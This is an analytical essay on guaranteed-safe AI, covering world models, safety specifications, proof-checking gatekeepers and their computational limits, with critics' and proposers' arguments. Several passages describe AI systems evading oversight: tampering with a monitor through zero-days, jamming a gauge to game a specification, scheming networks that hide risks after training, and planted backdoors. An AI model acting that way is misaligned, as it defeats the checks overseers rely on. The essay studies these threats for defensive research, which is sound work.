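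The owner of a machine also needs to know that it is the one described in the proof, since it might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie a certificate to a particular system, though the owner would still have to trust the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with the hardware. Engineers would build larger systems from simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a physics-based proof and a way to reveal tampering. Starting there makes sense because attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the chips they run on.

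Dickson also argues that the gravest threats are too complex to model. If nobody can prove that a drone will never hurt anyone or that a chatbot will never misinform, he sees even less hope of proving that people won't lose control of an advanced AI. Ammann replies that the method confines the AI and checks its outputs, so the model only has to cover the domain where those outputs take effect, not how an AI might rebel. This makes the modeling task smaller for an AI that sets switches on a grid, but not for one that advises people, because the advice can affect anything they do.

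Replying to Dickson, Martinez Suñe objects that the approach never relied on a zero failure rate, because a specification may permit a stated probability of harm. Permitting some probability of harm makes the guarantee more modest but doesn't make the model easier to write. To prove that harm has a probability below 1 in 10,000, the modeller needs defensible probabilities for the events that lead to it, or a range of probabilities that holds in every case.

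Dickson says that a verifier would need detailed and complete data about the initial state of the world, and that nobody can collect such data for a human body or brain. Ammann answers that complete data are necessary only for exact predictions. The tank example partly supports her. If a gauge reads 5 litres and may be wrong by 1 litre either way, the tank starts with at most 6 litres and 23 plans still pass. If there is no gauge and the tank might hold anything up to 10 litres, the only plan that passes is to add nothing. A verifier can work with incomplete measurements, but it approves fewer outputs as the measurements get worse.

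### Whether the problem has only moved

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library, raises a different complaint in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He tells the proposers that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Developers now have to show that a model matches reality closely enough and that the verification is sound, instead of showing that an AI is safe. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing the dangers directly and asking why each one would or wouldn't be a problem.

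Dalrymple and colleagues argue that any strategy for safe AI must rest on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. Ammann adds that her approach doesn't obviously need more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than other approaches.

Moving a problem is worthwhile if it becomes easier to solve, and sometimes it does. Engineers can inspect a model of a grid in a way that nobody can inspect a large neural network. But Hatfield-Dodds is right that writing an assumption down doesn't make it true. The tank's operator finds out about the rain only if somebody does threat modelling and asks what else could fill the tank. Once the causes are listed, the proof is valuable because it covers every combination of them, including combinations that nobody would think to examine.

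In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds also called it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound overapproximations are feasible. A vacuous one would be like the tank model that rejects every plan. His objection is too strong as a general statement, since engineers already use hand-written models to verify aircraft controllers. It is more plausible for open-ended settings, where he says he would be persuaded by a demonstration but not by further papers.

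### DNA synthesis as a hard case

DNA synthesis machines build strands of DNA to order, and somebody could use one to make a dangerous virus. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a provably safe machine. *Provably Safe AI*, by Goldhaber and Omohundro, describes the Tegmark and Omohundro strategy as one part of the broader guaranteed-safe family. Critics see the example as proof of overreach. Dickson says that predicting whether a virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body at the level of molecules. Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", given that scientists can't identify about 40 per cent of the RNA in humans.

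Much of the disagreement comes from the fact that people have proposed at least four different checks under the same name.

| Check | What the sequence must satisfy | What the model must describe |
|---|---|---|
| Omohundro's approved list | It is on a list of sequences that a biosafety board considers safe | The machine and the ways of tampering with it |
| A forbidden list | It is not one of certain known pathogens | The machine, and the ways of disguising or assembling a forbidden sequence |
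| Ammann's cell-entry check | No protein it codes for can help a virus into a human cell | How viral proteins interact with the surface of human cells |
| The broad screening in Dalrymple and colleagues | The risk of harmful uses, including toxic chemicals, stays below a bound | How molecular structure relates to disease |

Omohundro replied to Hatfield-Dodds that he and Tegmark "certainly weren't proposing" an automatic judgement of which sequences are safe for humans. The proof would show only that a rogue AI can't make the machine produce a sequence that isn't on the approved list. This is a claim about a machine, which engineers could plausibly model. The board would judge the biology without a proof that its judgement is correct, and researchers would have to wait for it to approve every new sequence. Hatfield-Dodds's objection does apply to the broad screening, which needs a model of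 how molecules cause disease.

Ammann puts her check between these extremes. To guarantee that a particular virus won't infect a human, she proposes simulating how every protein the virus codes for interacts with every protein on the outer membrane of human cells. Each simulation would cover a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius and show whether the viral protein can get the virus into the cell. If none can, she concludes that the virus isn't virulent. The check ignores everything that happens after entry and treats any virus that can get in as dangerous, so it would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

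For the narrow claim that a virus can't enter human cells, this approach has the right form for a sound overapproximation, but it would be sound only if it never missed a way in. Influenza viruses attach to sialic acid, a sugar on the surface of cells, so a check that modelled only proteins could overlook them. HIV normally uses two different surface proteins in turn, so checking one pair at a time is risky. The simulation of each pair would also need a guaranteed bound on its error, not just a good average record at predicting which proteins bind. Viruses also mutate after somebody has made them, so a result for the original virus might not hold for its descendants.

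The check is unsound for the wider claim that a sequence is harmless, even if it finds every route of viral entry. A gene for a bacterial toxin can lead to deaths without any virus entering a cell, and a virus that attacks only crops would pass the check. The specification in the joint paper covers far more than viral entry, so Ammann's check could be only one part of screening against that specification.

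Ammann presents the simple check as the start of a larger plan. Laboratories would stockpile antibodies against each threatening protein, and machines would refuse to make only the fragments that no antibody can neutralise. This would allow many useful sequences that the simple check rejects. Ammann says the plan is too hard for current capabilities and offers it partly as an illustration.

### Writing the safety specification

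The screening example also depends heavily on how "harmful" is defined. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything people might want in every context. Level 3 consists of hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise. Engineers write these routinely, for example when they require a drone to stay inside a safe region. The next two levels cover specifications that use neural networks to define human concepts and specifications that AI systems assemble from parts people can audit. Level 6 consists of comprehensive hand-written specifications, which take far more effort than those at level 3.

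The joint paper gives a candidate definition of harm. It assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and sets a default utility for the situation. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default when some alternative action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a doctor's treatment leaves a patient at 0.6, and another available treatment would have led to 0.9. The doctor has harmed the patient if the default is 0.8, but not if it is 0.5. The formula is exact, but somebody has to choose the default and supply the causal model. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and say applying it in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

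People often replace a difficult concept with something easier to measure. For the tank, an engineer might require that the gauge never reads above 10. In normal use, this is equivalent to keeping the level at or below 10, but a plan that jams the gauge would also satisfy the requirement. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The better an AI is at finding plans, the more accurate the specification has to be.

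Many different accounts of what people want can fit the same data on human behaviour, even if the data are unlimited, so a specification learned from that data may be wrong. The learned specification is also usually a neural network that nobody can interpret.

For physical systems, it often helps to specify the behaviour of the whole system. Nobody can say formally what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in every image, but a rule that a self-driving car must not hit anyone is much easier to state. Ammann wants to specify which states a system must avoid, rather than capture human preferences in full. Sometimes it may be enough to prove that a simpler backup controller could still bring the system to safety. Ammann also expects AI to help people find gaps in their specifications by producing surprising examples that satisfy them.

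Guaranteed-safe AI methods work when people can describe the states to avoid in physical terms. They don't help much with a chatbot, because whether advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what they do with it. A rule against advice that the AI believes to be harmful would remove the need to model the recipient, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs.

### Where the proposers expect the method to work

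Ammann says the method is best suited to domains that scientists understand well and where chaotic dynamics don't dominate. She names electricity grids, supply chains, and research and development processes. Dalrymple's list of possible demonstrations for ARIA also included clinical trial design and channel allocation in mobile phone networks. Ammann excludes chatbots because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. She also considers the method less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions, unless those actions average out.

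A grid full of human customers can still be a good candidate because their individual choices average out. Suppose each of a million households has a 1 per cent chance of boiling a kettle in a given minute. If they act independently, about 10,000 kettles will be on, and the number will rarely be off by more than 300, so there is no need to model any single household. But if half of them are watching the same football match, the number at half-time could be many times higher. A sound model has to allow for such surges, and for anything the AI can do to cause them, such as cutting the price of electricity for everyone at once.

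The examples in the joint paper go beyond this scope. They include a medical agent whose world model covers the human body, and an agent that would stabilise the climate by geoengineering. Dalrymple and colleagues say that some of their examples are ambitious and not yet realised. Still, climate models are a poor fit for a method that works best without chaotic dynamics, and medical advice depends on individual patients.

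In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds says he finds it frustrating that the scope of guaranteed-safe AI shifts with the argument. He says advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when discussing feasibility, but about the need for rigorous guarantees on current or near-future AI, most of which works in natural language, when discussing importance. He acknowledges that these are often different advocates.

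Ammann replies that narrow applications can still reduce large risks. If verified systems ran the water supply and the power grid, a hostile AI or a terrorist group would have fewer ways to cause a disaster. She also expects that the same workflow could produce many such applications, which together would cover a wide range of uses. This is a reasonable case for working on the method, but it changes the method's purpose. A verified grid controller makes the grid harder to attack, but gives no guarantee about a general-purpose assistant that a company releases without a gatekeeper.

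## Whether the world model must know as much as the AI it checks

A model of an electricity grid can leave out almost everything a capable AI knows, from organic chemistry to contract law. What a model can leave out is less obvious when the AI writes software or designs medicines. Some critics suspect that a useful model would have to predict the world about as well as the AI does. Building the world model would then be as hard as building the AI, and people would also need to be able to read it.

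### A screen that an AI could tamper with

The argument grew out of an example by Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher. He was responding to an early version of Dalrymple's plan, as described in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023). (Dalrymple is known online as davidad.) Under this plan, near-human AI systems would help people build a detailed simulation of the world, and developers would then train and verify a powerful AI inside it. The plan assumed the simulation could be precise enough that behaviour verified in it would carry over to reality. Dalrymple thought the project would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

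Roger asked about something much smaller, a screen that shows which Python program is running on his computer. An AI might tamper with the screen by exploiting a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's makers. He asked whether the world model would have to contain every zero-day, or engineers would have to verify all the software and hardware. The only other option he saw was a cautious model that readily flags anything unfamiliar as a possible zero-day.

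Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, used the example in a 2024 forum discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The gatekeeper must stop code that hides a dangerous vulnerability.
2. It can treat two programs differently only if the world model predicts different consequences for them.
3. If the model can't tell safe code from code with a hidden vulnerability, the gatekeeper must block both or let both through.
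4. Telling them apart takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI has.
5. A model that lets useful code through therefore needs nearly the AI's intelligence.

Greenblatt concluded that building such a model in readable form would very probably be unworkable, even with vast amounts of AI labour. He added that making the model cautious would help little, because a cautious model that can't make the distinction would never let any code run.

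The first three steps are sound, but the fourth is too strong. A gatekeeper doesn't have to recognise vulnerabilities if it can recognise some safe programs. Suppose the AI submits 100 programs, one of which contains a hidden vulnerability, and the model is good enough to support safety proofs for 40 of the others. The gatekeeper runs those 40 and blocks the other 60, including the dangerous one, even though nobody has found the flaw. Developers could also train the AI to write code that is easy to prove safe.

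The AI can do the difficult work of finding proofs, while the world model only supplies the rules for judging them. For a program, these rules mainly define what each instruction does, and they can be far simpler than the knowledge an expert uses to find or hide a flaw. Roger retells a story in which James Gosler hid malicious code in an application only 3,000 lines long in 1987, and none of the analysts at the US National Security Agency could find it. The story shows how hard it is to find a flaw by reading code, but those analysts couldn't reject a program just because it came without a proof.

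Greenblatt's argument is stronger when the rules are incomplete. For example, reading the same row of a memory chip many times can flip bits in neighbouring rows. If a proof about a program assumes that memory changes only when written to, it can't rule out an attack that uses this effect. An AI that discovered such an effect before the engineers did would know something that the world model needed to include.

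### Predicting only what the specification mentions

Joar Skalse, co-first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with Dalrymple, replied to Greenblatt that the world model need not predict everything as well as the AI does. It only needs to be good at predicting "the variables that are important for the safety ...", and only for outputs that the AI may produce.

Greenblatt answered that a few variables can depend on almost everything else. He compared Skalse's proposal to asking for a text predictor that only has to predict scientific papers in lower case. Predicting those papers would still require understanding the science.

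The water tank shows how both can be right. The level depends on how much water drains out, which depends on whether leaves block the outlet, which depends on the wind. But the engineer doesn't need a weather forecast, because the model already allows for any outflow between 0 and 2 litres. A modeller can stop tracing causes at any quantity whose worst case is tolerable. On Roger's computer, the worst case for a piece of unexamined code is that it takes over the machine, so the modeller has to keep tracing.

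Greenblatt also asked what use a fully readable world model would be if it were only as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Skalse agreed that it would not help much in proving safety properties, because GPT-3's abilities are "wide but shallow". He wants models that are narrow but deep.

### Codes, bridges and medicines

Skalse's best example is cryptography, where people can prove a protocol unbreakable, given some assumptions, without predicting the people who use it. In the simplest case, a sender wants to transmit one secret bit. The sender and receiver agree in advance on the result of a coin flip, and the sender reverses the bit if the coin came up heads. An eavesdropper who sees the transmitted bit learns nothing about the secret, however intelligent they are, because both values remain as likely as before. The world model only has to include a fair coin whose result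 stays secret.

Most protocols in everyday use need a further assumption, for example that nobody can factor very large numbers quickly. An AI that discovered a fast method would break the guarantee. The world model can still leave out everything else the AI knows, and the assumption is explicit enough for mathematicians to study.

Skalse also says engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the whole climate. Theory has helped make bridges safer. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while the later failure rate is below 0.4 per cent per decade. But an AI that designed the bridge could exploit mistakes in the engineers' model, which an earthquake can't do. For example, it could choose a new alloy that corrodes in a way the model leaves out. The operator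 could prevent this by allowing only well-understood steel, which restricts the outputs as Skalse suggests but gives up any benefit from better materials.

A drug's toxicity is harder to model. The specification may cover only whether a patient is harmed, but the answer can depend on what the liver turns the drug into and how that product affects other organs. A world model that allowed for every possible reaction would lead the verifier to reject every drug. Skalse thinks a detailed model of the human body could let people prove whether a chemical is harmful to swallow, and that AI tools could plausibly help build one fairly soon. He acknowledges that no such model exists yet and that people couldn't currently run inference on one at scale.

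A world model can cover far fewer subjects than the AI it checks, but it can't safely leave out what the AI knows about the matters its outputs affect. For example, a model of the body could omit most of what a drug-designing AI knows, including everything it knows about other subjects. But it would have to match the AI's knowledge of toxicity, at least for the kinds of molecule the AI may propose. If the AI knows a way to poison people that the model leaves out, the gatekeeper could approve a poison.

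Dalrymple and colleagues argue that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. In many of the most worrying scenarios, an AI carries out complicated plans with high reliability, which it can do only if it can predict their results. This is a good reply to the claim that the world is too chaotic to model, but it does little to answer Greenblatt, because the accurate model in this argument is inside the dangerous AI. The gatekeeper also has a larger task than the AI, because it needs a model that holds for every plan it might approve, while the AI needs to predict the results of only one plan to cause harm.

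### Simple rules and skilled play

Skalse argues that a world model can be simpler than the AI it checks because the rules of an environment are often simpler than skilled behaviour in it. A beginner can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, but playing well takes years. Skalse describes how developers might use the rules to show that a chess-playing AI can't lose within a certain number of moves.

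The usual approach would be to have people play against the AI, find ways to beat it, and train it against those, but any winning strategies they missed would still work. Skalse's alternative is to train a separate network to predict which moves are legal and what they do. Developers would test this model on a large sample of positions and use statistics to bound how often it is wrong. They would then verify that, according to this model, no sequence of legal moves within the chosen length beats the AI. During play, they could stop the AI whenever the real board contradicted the model.

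The argument applies even though the model of the rules is itself a black box. A position may be unlike anything in the chess AI's training but still be easy for the rules network, because a knight moves the same way wherever the other pieces are. Skalse calls this a toy example, since people could write the rules of chess by hand. He also notes that the chess AI might target the model's errors. Suppose the network has learned every rule except en passant, a pawn capture that is legal only immediately after certain moves. Random tests would seldom reveal the gap, but an opponent could use the capture to win a game that the verifier had declared safe.

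The analogy holds well for systems whose rules people already know. The equations for current in a power grid are much simpler than a good strategy for running the grid, and the definition of a programming language is simpler than the skill of writing programs in it. In both, the specification can also use the same terms as the rules, just as checkmate is defined by how the pieces move.

In medicine, by contrast, the compact laws of physics aren't enough to predict how a patient will react to a drug. For an AI that advises people, there is no agreed list of rules. The most attractive feature of the chess argument is that a small model can check a much more skilled player, but these examples show that this is possible mainly in domains that suit guaranteed-safe AI for other reasons.

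### Learned simulators

When people can't write the rules down, they can try to learn a world model from data. The simplest kind is a black-box simulator, a neural network that takes the present state and an action and predicts what happens next. Skalse suggests that developers could train the network to directly predict the quantities that define harm, such as the water level in the tank. A gatekeeper could then easily see whether the network predicts an overflow, but it would be hard to know whether to trust the prediction.

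Suppose the network predicts that a plan will end with 9 litres in the tank. If its error were never more than 0.1 litres per step, the level after three steps would be at most 9.3 litres and the plan would be safe. But tests can't establish such a limit. A network that is accurate to within 0.1 litres in 999 of 1,000 tests may be wrong by any amount in the remaining case, and an AI that searches through plans may tend to select cases of that kind.

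Skalse gives several examples of networks that learned the wrong pattern. One was supposed to tell types of military tank apart but learned to tell night from day. Another was supposed to collect coins in a game but learned to move to the right. Both patterns fitted the training data. A network trained on data from a water tank during dry weeks could similarly learn that the level never rises while the inlet is shut.

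Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a network could also contain a deliberately planted flaw that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger. They make this point about the AI being checked, but it applies equally to a simulator that does the checking.

Skalse would use a learned model only in situations similar to its training data, where theory might limit its errors, and would switch the AI off if a prediction failed. Switching off helps if harm builds up slowly, as it does in the tank, but not if the model wrongly predicted that a medicine was harmless. People can inspect the simulator's training data and test results, but they can't read its reasons for a prediction. The University of York, discussing self-driving vehicles, says assurance takes "more than accurate prediction alone" and asks for structured representations that link the surroundings, the assumptions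 and the safety constraints.

### World models written by language models

Language models can make the world model much easier to inspect by writing it as a probabilistic program, which is a program that makes random choices. A program for the tank might specify that rain falls on one day in ten, that a rainy day adds at most a litre, and that between 0 and 2 litres drain away at each step. Running it many times shows how often a plan leads to an overflow. An engineer can read each line and point out errors, such as a rate of rainfall that is too low.

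Kolly and Segerie describe a way to train a language model for this work. Developers start with a large collection of models written in a formal language such as PRISM, which is designed for systems that involve chance. They ask the language model to describe each one in ordinary English, then train it to turn those descriptions back into the formal versions. Experts would build a large world model from small changes, each simple enough for one specialist to understand fully.

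The plan involves reading about 2 million scientific papers, although Kolly and Segerie expect only a handful to contain crucial information. If every paper added one line to the model and a specialist could check 100 lines a day, checking each line once would take 20,000 working days, or about 80 person-years. A large scientific project could manage that, but the estimate doesn't include checking how the lines interact.

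A missing line is also harder to spot than a wrong one, because every line in a program that leaves out rain may be correct. Data can expose some omissions. A program without rain gives zero probability to the water level rising while the inlet is shut, so a single reliable record of such a rise refutes it. But this works only after somebody has recorded the event, and an AI may find a way to cause harm that has never happened before.

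Dalrymple and colleagues expect accuracy to be one of the main difficulties with this approach. Skalse, writing about readable programs in general, thinks people could replace much of human reasoning with programs they understand, particularly where experts can explain how they reached an answer. But he expects that in some domains developers will have to keep some unreadable components to get competitive performance. An auditor could then read most of the model but would have to trust a network for the rest.

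Kolly and Segerie also say that the plan seems to need language models with roughly the abilities of an artificial general intelligence, so they partly concede Greenblatt's point. The finished world model can be simple enough to read, but producing it may take an AI about as capable as the one the gatekeeper is supposed to check. Being able to read the world model would not settle whether people can trust the AI that wrote it.

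### Weighing many theories

Both approaches can fail because the modeller settles on one theory that turns out to be wrong. Bengio proposes weighing many hypotheses at once to avoid this. As he explained in a 2023 talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, the proposal relies on Bayesian posteriors. A posterior is the probability of a theory given the data. Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's initial probability by how well it predicted the data, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A theory that fits the data poorly becomes less probable but isn't ruled out at once.

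Suppose an engineer has two theories about the tank. Under the clear theory, the outlet never blocks, and the plan 2, 2, 2 overflows the tank with probability 1 in 48, or 2.1 per cent. Under the leaves theory, the outlet is blocked on one day in ten. An overflow is certain on blocked days, so the overall risk is 11.9 per cent. The engineer initially gives the theories equal weight and will accept a risk of up to 5 per cent.

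| Clear days in a row | Weight of the leaves theory | Average predicted risk | Highest risk among theories with at least 5% weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 7.0% | 11.9% |
| 10 | 26% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 20 | 11% | 3.1% | 11.9% |
| 28 | 4.97% | 2.6% | 2.1% |

A gatekeeper that used the average would approve the plan after ten clear days. But if the leaves theory is true, there is still a 35 per cent chance of ten clear days in a row. A cautious gatekeeper would use the worst theory that remains plausible and wait for 28 clear days in a row, which have only a 5 per cent chance of happening under the leaves theory.

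The 5 per cent cut-off has a mathematical justification. Let P(T\*) be the initial weight of the true theory T\*, and P(T\*|D) its weight after data D. If T\* is true, the expected value of 1/P(T\*|D) never rises from one observation to the next. By Ville's inequality, the chance of 1/P(T\*|D) ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value is then at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true theory never falls below δ × P(T\*). In the tank example, P(T\*) is 0.5, so with δ at 0.1 the weight stays above 0.05 with probability at least 90 per cent.

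This leads to a bound on harm. Let h(T, a) be the probability that action a causes harm if theory T is true. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ:

h(T\*, a) ≤ max over T of [P(T|D) × h(T, a)] / [δ × P(T\*)]

The maximum is taken over all the theories, including the true one, so it is at least P(T\*|D) × h(T\*, a). Dividing the maximum by the lowest weight the true theory is likely to have gives the bound. To apply it, an AI has to search for a theory that is plausible and predicts harm. The observations don't have to be independent, which matters because an AI's actions affect what it observes next.

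The bound can be very loose. After 20 clear days, it gives 37 per cent for the plan 2, 2, 2, although even the leaves theory predicts only 11.9 per cent. Taking the worst theory above the cut-off directly, as in the table, gives a tighter bound. But both versions assume that the true theory is on the list, that somebody can specify its initial weight, and that the AI calculates the weights exactly. If the real danger is rain, and neither theory includes rain, no number of clear days will make the guarantee valid.

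A longer list of theories is more likely to include the true one, but it also makes the gatekeeper more cautious. With a million equally weighted theories, the cut-off falls to 1 in 10 million, and one strange theory above it can lead the gatekeeper to veto an action. Greenblatt asked how anybody who was conservative over a million models would ever do anything. Skalse replied that many theories can agree on what matters. For a building chosen at random, each possible floor plan may have a probability below one in a million, yet the building almost certainly has a door. This answers the objection for a gatekeeper that averages over the theories, but not for one that goes by the worst plausible theory, because a single floor plan without a door would be enough for a veto.

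Greenblatt also doubted that Bayesian methods would generalise better than ordinary networks. He argued that if the theories are neural networks, many of the likely ones will share a false pattern, such as mistaking night for one type of tank. He thought that training several networks and comparing their answers would give most of the benefit. Skalse answered that comparing a handful of networks doesn't help much in practice, and that a Bayesian method might represent the alternatives with much less computation. He conceded that this is speculation until somebody has a concrete algorithm to analyse.

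Dalrymple and colleagues describe two ways to approximate the weights for a realistic list of theories. Developers can train a generative flow network, a neural network that produces theories roughly in proportion to their weights. They can also use sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps a population of candidate theories and updates it as data arrive, favouring those that predict well. Developers can combine the methods by using the network to suggest candidates and training it on those that survive.

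How much a person can audit depends on the form of the theories. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest favouring theories that a computer can translate into ordinary language and back with little loss. An expert could then read the theory behind a rejection. Auditing an approval would be much harder, because the expert would also need to know that the network had not missed a more alarming theory.

### Latent knowledge

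A learned model may contain the right information in a form the gatekeeper can't access. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge." Latent quantities are ones that nobody observes directly but that a model may represent internally to make its predictions.

Suppose developers train a large network to predict the tank's gauge readings. To do this well, the network may come to represent the true water level and whether the gauge is jammed. The developers then train a second, smaller network, called a reporter, to extract the water level from the large network's internal activity. Their training examples come from days when the gauge works, so the level and the reading are the same. A reporter that gives the true level and one that gives the gauge reading would both fit these examples perfectly, so the developers can't tell from the examples which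 one they have trained. If an AI later jams the gauge at 9 litres while the tank overflows, a reporter that gives the gauge reading will output 9.

Greenblatt argued that the hard part is getting a model from which people can read every relevant quantity, and which predicts those quantities as well as the AI does. He agreed that people would be fine if they had one. They might not even need a formal definition of harm, because they could usually judge the outcomes themselves. Skalse was also not optimistic about extracting such quantities from a black box trained only to predict raw sensor data. He preferred to train directly on the hidden quantities or to have people and language models write the world model.

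Direct training works for the tank because engineers can jam the gauge on purpose and measure the actual level with a dipstick. It is harder when nobody can create and label realistic examples of the danger. For example, a drug company can't poison people with new compounds to collect training data.

Roger doubts that even a Bayesian model can be "conservative in the right way" unless somebody solves this problem. He worries that a network could be scheming, meaning that it behaves well in training to pursue other aims later. Such a network might report risks properly on the training data and hide them afterwards. Skalse's argument depends on the world model not doing this, although the AI being checked might. He thinks scheming is unlikely in a network trained only to predict, unless it learns to model something that might scheme, such as a person. He says developers would need some further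 property, such as interpretability or a theoretical limit on the network's errors, to guarantee that it won't happen.

Greenblatt doubted that the line between a world model and an agent would be so clear, since reasoning well about the world involves choosing what to think about. He also pointed out that a trustworthy predictor as capable as the AI would be useful without any proofs, because developers could have it monitor the AI. On this view, a learned world model good enough for the gatekeeper would already remove most of the danger from scheming.

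### How dependence on architecture returns

A gatekeeper with a learned world model still treats plans the same whichever AI submits them. But people now have to trust a second neural network, and their reasons for trusting it depend on how it is built. They could study its internal workings, using methods that developers have to fit to the design, or try to prove that its errors stay within limits, which makes verification more demanding. Relying on how well the network generalises also depends on its design. Skalse has written elsewhere that different designs, including transformers and an older one called the LSTM, generalise in noticeably different ways. He thinks such differences could greatly affect how likely a network is to develop goals of its own.

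This also weakens a comparison Skalse makes in favour of guaranteed-safe AI. He expects building a detailed world model to be hard, but no harder than the problems facing other alignment research, such as working out what happens inside neural networks. If the world model is a neural network, its developers may have to solve both problems.

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, a 2023 essay, is more hopeful. It argues that an advanced AI will keep its knowledge of the world in a separate module, whose many parts share a consistent format and correspond to concepts people recognise. Researchers might then learn to read the whole module at once, without understanding the AI's goals or habits of thought. If every capable system organised its knowledge this way, the choice of architecture would matter much less. But this is a prediction about future networks, and a safety case would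 need evidence that it is true of the network in use.

A world model written as a readable program avoids most of this dependence, because engineers can keep the program when they replace the AI that wrote it. But they can keep it only while it covers what the new AI knows about the domain. If the new AI discovers a form of toxicity that the program omits, someone has to extend the program, and the new AI may be the only system able to do it.

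## The cost of checking a plan or program against a world model

Even with an adequate world model, a gatekeeper needs a demonstration that each output is safe according to that model. When the output is a plan or a program, the check doesn't involve the weights of the AI that produced it, so a bigger AI doesn't by itself make the check require more computation. The amount of computation depends on the world model, the specification and the output. The water tank check took three additions, but a check for a power grid or a computer chip can require more computation than any computer could perform.

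### Finding a proof and checking one

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A checker confirms each step once, so checking time grows roughly in proportion to the proof's length. Finding the proof is much harder. If ten steps are possible at every point, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible lists of 100 steps, and nearly all of them fail to prove the result. Dalrymple and colleagues compare a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise.

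Even if each line of a proof is quick to check, the proof may have too many lines to check. Or a short proof may exist, but nobody finds it. The gatekeeper then rejects a safe plan, and the operator can't tell it apart from an unsafe one.

Chip designers have dealt with slow verification for decades. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median project to design a custom chip spends 60 per cent of its time on verification, including testing. It also reports that even small circuit modules can take days to verify and that some checks never finish.

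### How the number of states grows

Model checking verifies a system by examining every state it can reach. Suppose the tank's model records the level in whole litres, with 11 safe levels from 0 to 10, and anything higher counts as a failure. A program marks the levels at which the tank may start, then every level that can follow from those, and continues until it finds nothing new. If it never reaches a failure, the tank is safe for any number of steps. The program needs to examine each possible change of level only once. For more complicated properties too, the work is polynomial in the number of states, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of that number.

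The number of states grows exponentially with the number of parts, a problem computer scientists call state explosion. Twenty connected tanks with 11 possible states each have 11²⁰ joint states, or about 6.7 × 10²⁰. A computer that examined a billion of them per second would take about 21,000 years, and one more tank would multiply that time by 11.

Modern tools use formulas to describe many states instead of listing them one at a time. For example, the formula "every tank holds at most 8 litres" covers about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ joint states. A solver then searches for a case that satisfies the formula but violates the specification. This often works well, but no known method is fast for every system.

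There are strong reasons to think that no such method exists. Engineers write many chip requirements in linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "the buffer will always become full again". Giacobbe and colleagues note that checking a hardware design against such a requirement is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the problem's size, however long it takes.

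This result also limits certificates. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. If every correct chip design had such a certificate, PSPACE would equal NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Some correct designs therefore probably have no such certificate for an AI to find, however capable it is.

Exact probabilities are also hard to compute. Suppose a water network has 100 valves, each independently stuck with probability one half, and the model determines which combinations of stuck valves cause a flood. The probability of a flood is the number of combinations that cause one divided by 2¹⁰⁰, so computing the probability exactly also gives the number of combinations. Counting them is at least as hard as finding out whether there are any. Exact inference in probabilistic models is #P-hard in general, which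 means it is at least as hard as every counting problem of this kind.

### Hard in the worst case

These results concern the hardest systems of a given size. If the usual conjectures are true, the results rule out a method that is fast for every system, but they don't show that any particular grid or program is hard to verify. For example, twenty unconnected tanks have as many joint states as twenty connected by pipes, but a verifier can check the unconnected tanks one at a time.

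In tests by Giacobbe and colleagues, the size of a chip design alone said little about how long it took to check. They ran nuXmv, an established academic model checker, on ten versions of a circuit that sends data one bit at a time. It finished each within four seconds, because the part that grew from version to version did no arithmetic. On a circuit that counts clock ticks before sending a signal, the checking time rose from 2.5 seconds for the smallest version to 74 minutes for the twelfth, and nuXmv did not finish the thirteenth in five hours.

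Unlike someone who must verify whatever arrives, a gatekeeper can also set a time limit and reject any output whose proof is missing or too long, so a hostile AI gains nothing by submitting a plan that is hard to check. The gatekeeper needs only one useful plan with a manageable proof. For new software, the AI can often arrange the program to make the proof easy. It has less freedom with an existing power grid, where the lines and generators already affect one another in ways the plan can't change, so worst-case hardness is a more serious concern there.

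### Splitting a system into parts

The main remedy for state explosion is to verify the parts separately and then show that they fit together. In assume-guarantee reasoning, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli formulated, each part comes with an assumption about what it receives and a guarantee about what it sends out. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, reduce the check for each part to two conditions:

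- If the part is in a safe state and its input satisfies the assumption, its next state is safe.
- If the part is in a safe state, its output satisfies the guarantee.

Suppose twenty tanks stand in a row and each drains into the next. Every tank has an inlet valve that opens only when the tank holds 8 litres or less. The assumption for each tank is that at most 2 litres arrive in a step when the valve is open, and none when it is shut. The guarantee is that at most 2 litres leave in a step.

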